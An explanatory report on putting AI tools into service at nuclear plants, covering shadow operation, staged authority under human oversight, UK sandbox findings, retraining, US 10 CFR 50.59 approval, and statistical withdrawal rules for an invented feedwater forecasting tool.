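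On data assurance, they concluded that the data must be of high quality, properly controlled and representative of the plant, and that quantity alone is not enough. They suggested independent verification, records that let an auditor trace where the data came from, and tight limits to keep the AI from working outside the conditions it was trained on.

The participants also wanted AI to give reasons that people can quantify and audit, but found that explanations alone are insufficient when safety depends heavily on the output. This is sensible because an AI relying on a faulty gauge can give a clear and consistent explanation of a wrong answer. For such decisions, they emphasised defence in depth. A physics model or fixed rules could check the AI, or the AI could provide a second analysis alongside conventional methods.

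They stressed diverse and redundant barriers even more when a plant runs closer to its limits. This use differs from the other three because the plant gives up some margin in return for the AI's warning. Suppose the invented plant lowers its normal steam generator level from 50% to 45% because the AI should detect a failing pump sooner. If the AI misses the fault and the level falls by 2 points a minute, the crew has two and a half minutes less than before. When the AI only added a warning, a missed fault left the crew no worse off, as long as they kept up their own monitoring. If the other barriers alone are good enough to justify the lower level, the plant doesn't need the AI to run at that level. Otherwise, part of the safety claim depends on the AI, and the plant has to show how often the AI misses a failing pump.

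The participants did not settle how to produce such evidence. They found technical justification still a challenge, and recommended working groups to develop guidance on testing AI, setting its practical boundaries and managing the remaining risk. They also saw a legal complication in giving regulators live plant data, because it could shift some responsibility away from the operator.

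## Putting the system into service, watching it and withdrawing it

The RegLab participants left open how a plant could show that its AI works well enough to rely on. Some of the evidence can come only from the plant where the tool will run, and the plant needs to collect it before a wrong answer can do harm. The IAEA report describes a strategy in which a plant first runs a new system alongside the accepted method, then lets it advise an operator, and gives it more responsibility as experience builds. The report recommends that the plant document this strategy and specify how it will measure performance at each level of human oversight.

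### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the tool reads live plant data but nobody acts on its output. The plant in the invented feedwater case could start this once the tool has passed its simulator tests and engineers have connected it through a one-way link. The IAEA points out that failures at this stage have no consequences, that differences between the old and new methods may expose weaknesses in the old one, and that staff can get used to the tool. But a crew that can see live proposals may start to follow them, so it is safer to keep the proposals off the control-room screens and review them with the operators afterwards.

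Shadow operation is good for testing routine behaviour. Engineers can count missing readings, time thousands of computations, and compare forecasts with the levels that followed. The trial provides much less evidence about faults. If demands average one a year, a six-month trial has a 61% chance of including none. Most of the timings also come from quiet hours, when the network isn't carrying a flood of alarms.

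Months without a false proposal provide some evidence of how rare such proposals are. The plant can tolerate a needless proposal for a drastic power cut only about once a century. One year without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than once a century would take about 300 reactor-years without a false proposal.

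Even a real fault may not show whether the tool was right. Suppose the tool proposes cutting power by 25 points, but the crew cuts it by 35 and the steam generator level falls no lower than 29%. Nobody learns whether 25 points would have been enough. The tool should therefore also forecast the level after the crew's actual cut, so that engineers can compare the forecast with the gauge reading. They can then replay the fault in a simulator with the 25-point cut.

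### Advice to the crew

Before showing live proposals to the crew, the plant needs results from its simulator trials in which crews received wrong advice. Shadow operation can't show how a crew handles wrong advice, because nobody responds to the tool. The IAEA says that any evaluation should include the user's performance, since a person who accepts every recommendation will not catch the tool's errors.

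Once the tool is in service, operators' corrections can hide its mistakes. If the tool proposes too small a cut and the operator makes a larger one, the plant's records show a successful recovery. The software should therefore save every proposal before anyone changes it. Even with these records, five years at one reactor would include only about five demands on the tool. A tool that failed on one demand in five, on average, would still have about a one-in-three chance of handling all five correctly.

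### More authority

The next step would be to let the tool cut power itself while the crew watches. A good record as an adviser does not justify this, because the crew was there to catch its errors during that time. If the tool acts too quickly for the crew to correct its errors, it must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, instead of once in 100, and the plant needs about ten times as many tests to show this.

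The IAEA suggests that a system could eventually become fully autonomous after performing successfully under human oversight. This sequence is reasonable, provided the plant measures success by how often the system's own proposals are wrong. Counting only bad outcomes would miss the errors that the crew corrected.

### What the British sandbox projects concluded

British regulators have run exercises similar to RegLab, called regulatory sandboxes. ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a 2023 project on two uses of AI. The first was finding defects in plant structures, which human inspectors currently detect about 90% of the time. The AI could either advise on what to inspect or have the authority to decide that some parts need no inspection. The second was controlling a robot that handles highly radioactive material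 inside a sealed glovebox. Either a person would steer the robot's arms while AI helped prevent collisions, or the AI would do the work while a person watched remotely.

The participants recommended introducing AI in phases, with a separate hazard analysis for each way of using it. The phases should take account of how much authority the AI has, how serious a failure would be and whether the model keeps learning. They also said that a plant moving an AI to a new phase of operation should assume the existing training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise.

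They did not think it was currently possible to quantify the reliability of an AI component. If its failure could have significant consequences, they would set its probability of failure to 1 and judge the whole system on that basis. Under this rule, a long period of shadow operation can show that a tool is useful, but it can't lower the failure probability used in the safety case. The rule is a sensible default for a plant with little evidence. It seems too strict for a fixed model with a modest target of one failure in 100, if the plant has run enough realistic tests to support that figure.

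ONR's 2026 project also examined two uses of AI, both with models that stay fixed after training. In one, AI would sort X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer would review every image showing a defect that needs action but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. In the other, AI would help characterise nuclear waste, for example by estimating from video how runny a sludge is, so that an operator can decide how much to put in a storage skip.

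The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) concluded that when an AI's reliability is very uncertain, operators should generally start with stricter controls and may relax some of them as evidence accumulates. Designers need to allow for these changes from the start. ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would conflict with existing UK regulation, but each would need its own safety justification.

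Before a plant relaxes its controls on an AI system, it needs checks that can find rare errors. Suppose the AI missed a defect in one of every 1,000 welds it cleared. A radiographer who rechecks the images of 500 cleared welds has about a 40% chance of finding at least one such defect, so finding none would be weak grounds for checking fewer welds.

The project's accuracy figures for its weld and sludge systems are targets, not results from AI in service. The weld system is meant to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, and the preliminary target for the sludge system is to get at least two out of every three drops right. ONR reports only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions. The false alarm rate measured at Purdue came from a research reactor, so a power plant would need its own shadow operation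 to measure its monitor's false alarm rate.

### Fixed models, learning models and retraining

A fixed model keeps the same weights until developers replace it, whereas a continually learning model changes its weights in service. The 2023 sandbox participants recommended locking algorithms and controlling any modification. They thought a plant could use a continually learning system as an aid that safety does not depend on, but would be unlikely to justify using one for safety purposes.

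The IAEA warns that a self-training model can overfit its data through a reinforcement loop. For example, if the feedwater tool always proposes a 25-point cut and the crew always follows it, the new data contain only 25-point cuts. The model gets no evidence of whether a smaller cut would have worked, but each recovery appears to confirm its choice.

Fixed models go out of date as pumps and gauges age, so developers will eventually have to retrain them. Training often includes random choices, such as a network's starting weights, so retraining on the same data can produce a different model. The plant has to test the new version against the reliability target again, recalibrate its error bounds and recheck its operating envelope. It can reuse the simulator and the test procedure, but faults the developers used to improve the model are no longer a fair test. Engineers can also run the new version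 in shadow beside the old one and investigate every case in which the two disagree.

Other changes may need less work. ONR proposes an impact assessment to decide how much of the evidence each change affects. A new screen might need only display tests and an operator trial, while a new level gauge would also require engineers to recheck the forecasts and error bounds. Plants that buy AI from a supplier need a contract that prohibits untraceable updates, because the plant remains legally accountable.

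### When a US plant needs approval first

In the United States, a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 determines whether a plant needs NRC approval before it makes a change. The text in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* refers to the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Engineers can apply the rule in three steps:

1. Decide whether the modification affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If it affects none of these, it is not a "change" under the rule.
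2. Check whether it requires an amendment to the technical specifications. If so, the plant needs NRC approval.
3. Compare it with eight criteria. Meeting any one of them also means that the plant needs a licence amendment first.

Four of the criteria concern a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety. Two concern the possibility of a new type of accident or of a malfunction with a different result. The last two concern exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding, and departing from the approved methods of safety analysis.

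If the change meets none of the criteria, the plant can go ahead without prior approval. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

Running the feedwater tool in shadow mode through a one-way link would probably need no approval, provided the connection can't disturb the plant's instruments. It is less clear whether using the tool to advise the crew would need approval, because the procedures the rule covers include assumed operator actions and response times, and because the tool could cause extra trips. Direct control is the most likely of the three to need approval. If the safety analysis considers one feedwater valve closing by mistake, software that controls every feedwater valve could cause a malfunction with a different result by closing them all at once.

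The rule gives no number for "minimal" and does not mention AI. It is hard to apply to continual learning, because the plant has to evaluate a change before making it, and a model that keeps learning may change overnight. The British participants expected a similar difficulty with UK licence conditions on plant modifications and operating instructions.

US rules may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a proposal, issued on 1 July 2026 under an executive order, that would rewrite core rules, including those on how plants make modifications. The NRC's chairman expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported that proposed changes under the same order would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. A plant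 that plans to install AI in 2027 should check which rules are in force then.

### What to monitor and when to withdraw the tool

Engineers should write the withdrawal rules before the tool enters service, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month. Sample rules for the invented feedwater tool might look like this:

| What to monitor | How it can mislead | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|
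| Input drift | Readings can stay within their usual range while a gauge slowly becomes wrong | Withdraw if the average distance from the training data exceeds its highest weekly value from shadow operation for two weeks running |
| Interval coverage | Forecasts made close together share the same errors | Investigate after 10 misses in 100 independent forecasts at 95%; withdraw after 12 |
| Late answers | Computers are usually faster in quiet hours | Withdraw after 12 late answers in 1,000 timed runs when 5 are expected, or after one during a real fault |
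| Refusals | A low number may mean that the check for unfamiliar inputs has stopped working | Investigate if the monthly rate doubles; withdraw if the tool answers a test input that it should refuse |
| Crew overrides | A low number may mean good advice or a crew that has stopped checking | Withdraw if two of the five crews accept deliberately wrong advice in a year's simulator sessions |

The plant should also withdraw the tool after any harmful proposal during a real fault, even if the crew corrects it. If the tool fails on only one demand in 100, it has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in its first five demands. An early failure is therefore a strong reason to doubt the original figure.

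These checks need some independence from the AI. The 2023 sandbox participants suggested monitoring systems that work differently from the AI and can put it into a known safe state if it leaves its approved envelope. For an AI that only advises the crew, the safe state could mean removing its proposals from the screen and telling the crew to use the fallback.

### Twelve misses in 100 forecasts

Suppose engineers select one routine ten-minute forecast from each of 100 days and find that the true level fell outside the 95% interval 12 times. They expected five misses. If the intervals are correct and the forecasts independent, the chance of 12 or more is:

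**P = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 11**

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k forecasts miss. The result is about 0.0043, or one chance in 230. Checking a fresh batch of 100 forecasts four times a year would cause a needless withdrawal in about 1.7% of years, which is acceptable when the crew has a workable fallback. The plant should withdraw the tool first and investigate afterwards.

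The true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from 6% to 20%. If it is 12% and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, their standard deviation is about 3.8 points, or 1.26 times the stated 3. A forecast of 27% then carries about a 3% chance of a trip instead of 1%, and the lowest acceptable forecast rises to 28.8%. These figures come from routine forecasts, so the errors could be larger during a pump fault.

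Engineers should first check whether the misses cluster on a few neighbouring days, because the forecasts might then not be independent. They should also check the direction of the misses. If the true level was nearly always below the interval, a gauge that reads too high is a more likely cause than extra noise. After correcting the cause, they need to test the repair on new forecasts, because intervals widened to fit the original 100 are bound to look better on them.

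The withdrawal rule will not detect every real problem. If the true miss rate has doubled to 10%, a batch of 100 forecasts has only a 30% chance of containing the 12 or more misses that trigger withdrawal, and a 55% chance of containing the 10 or more that trigger an investigation. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, nearly 99% of batches would trigger withdrawal.

A withdrawn tool can return to shadow operation, so engineers can keep collecting data while they look for the cause. The shift supervisor should be able to withdraw it at any time, but restoring it should require an engineering review. The plant must also reverse any changes that relied on the tool, such as a lower normal water level in the steam generator.
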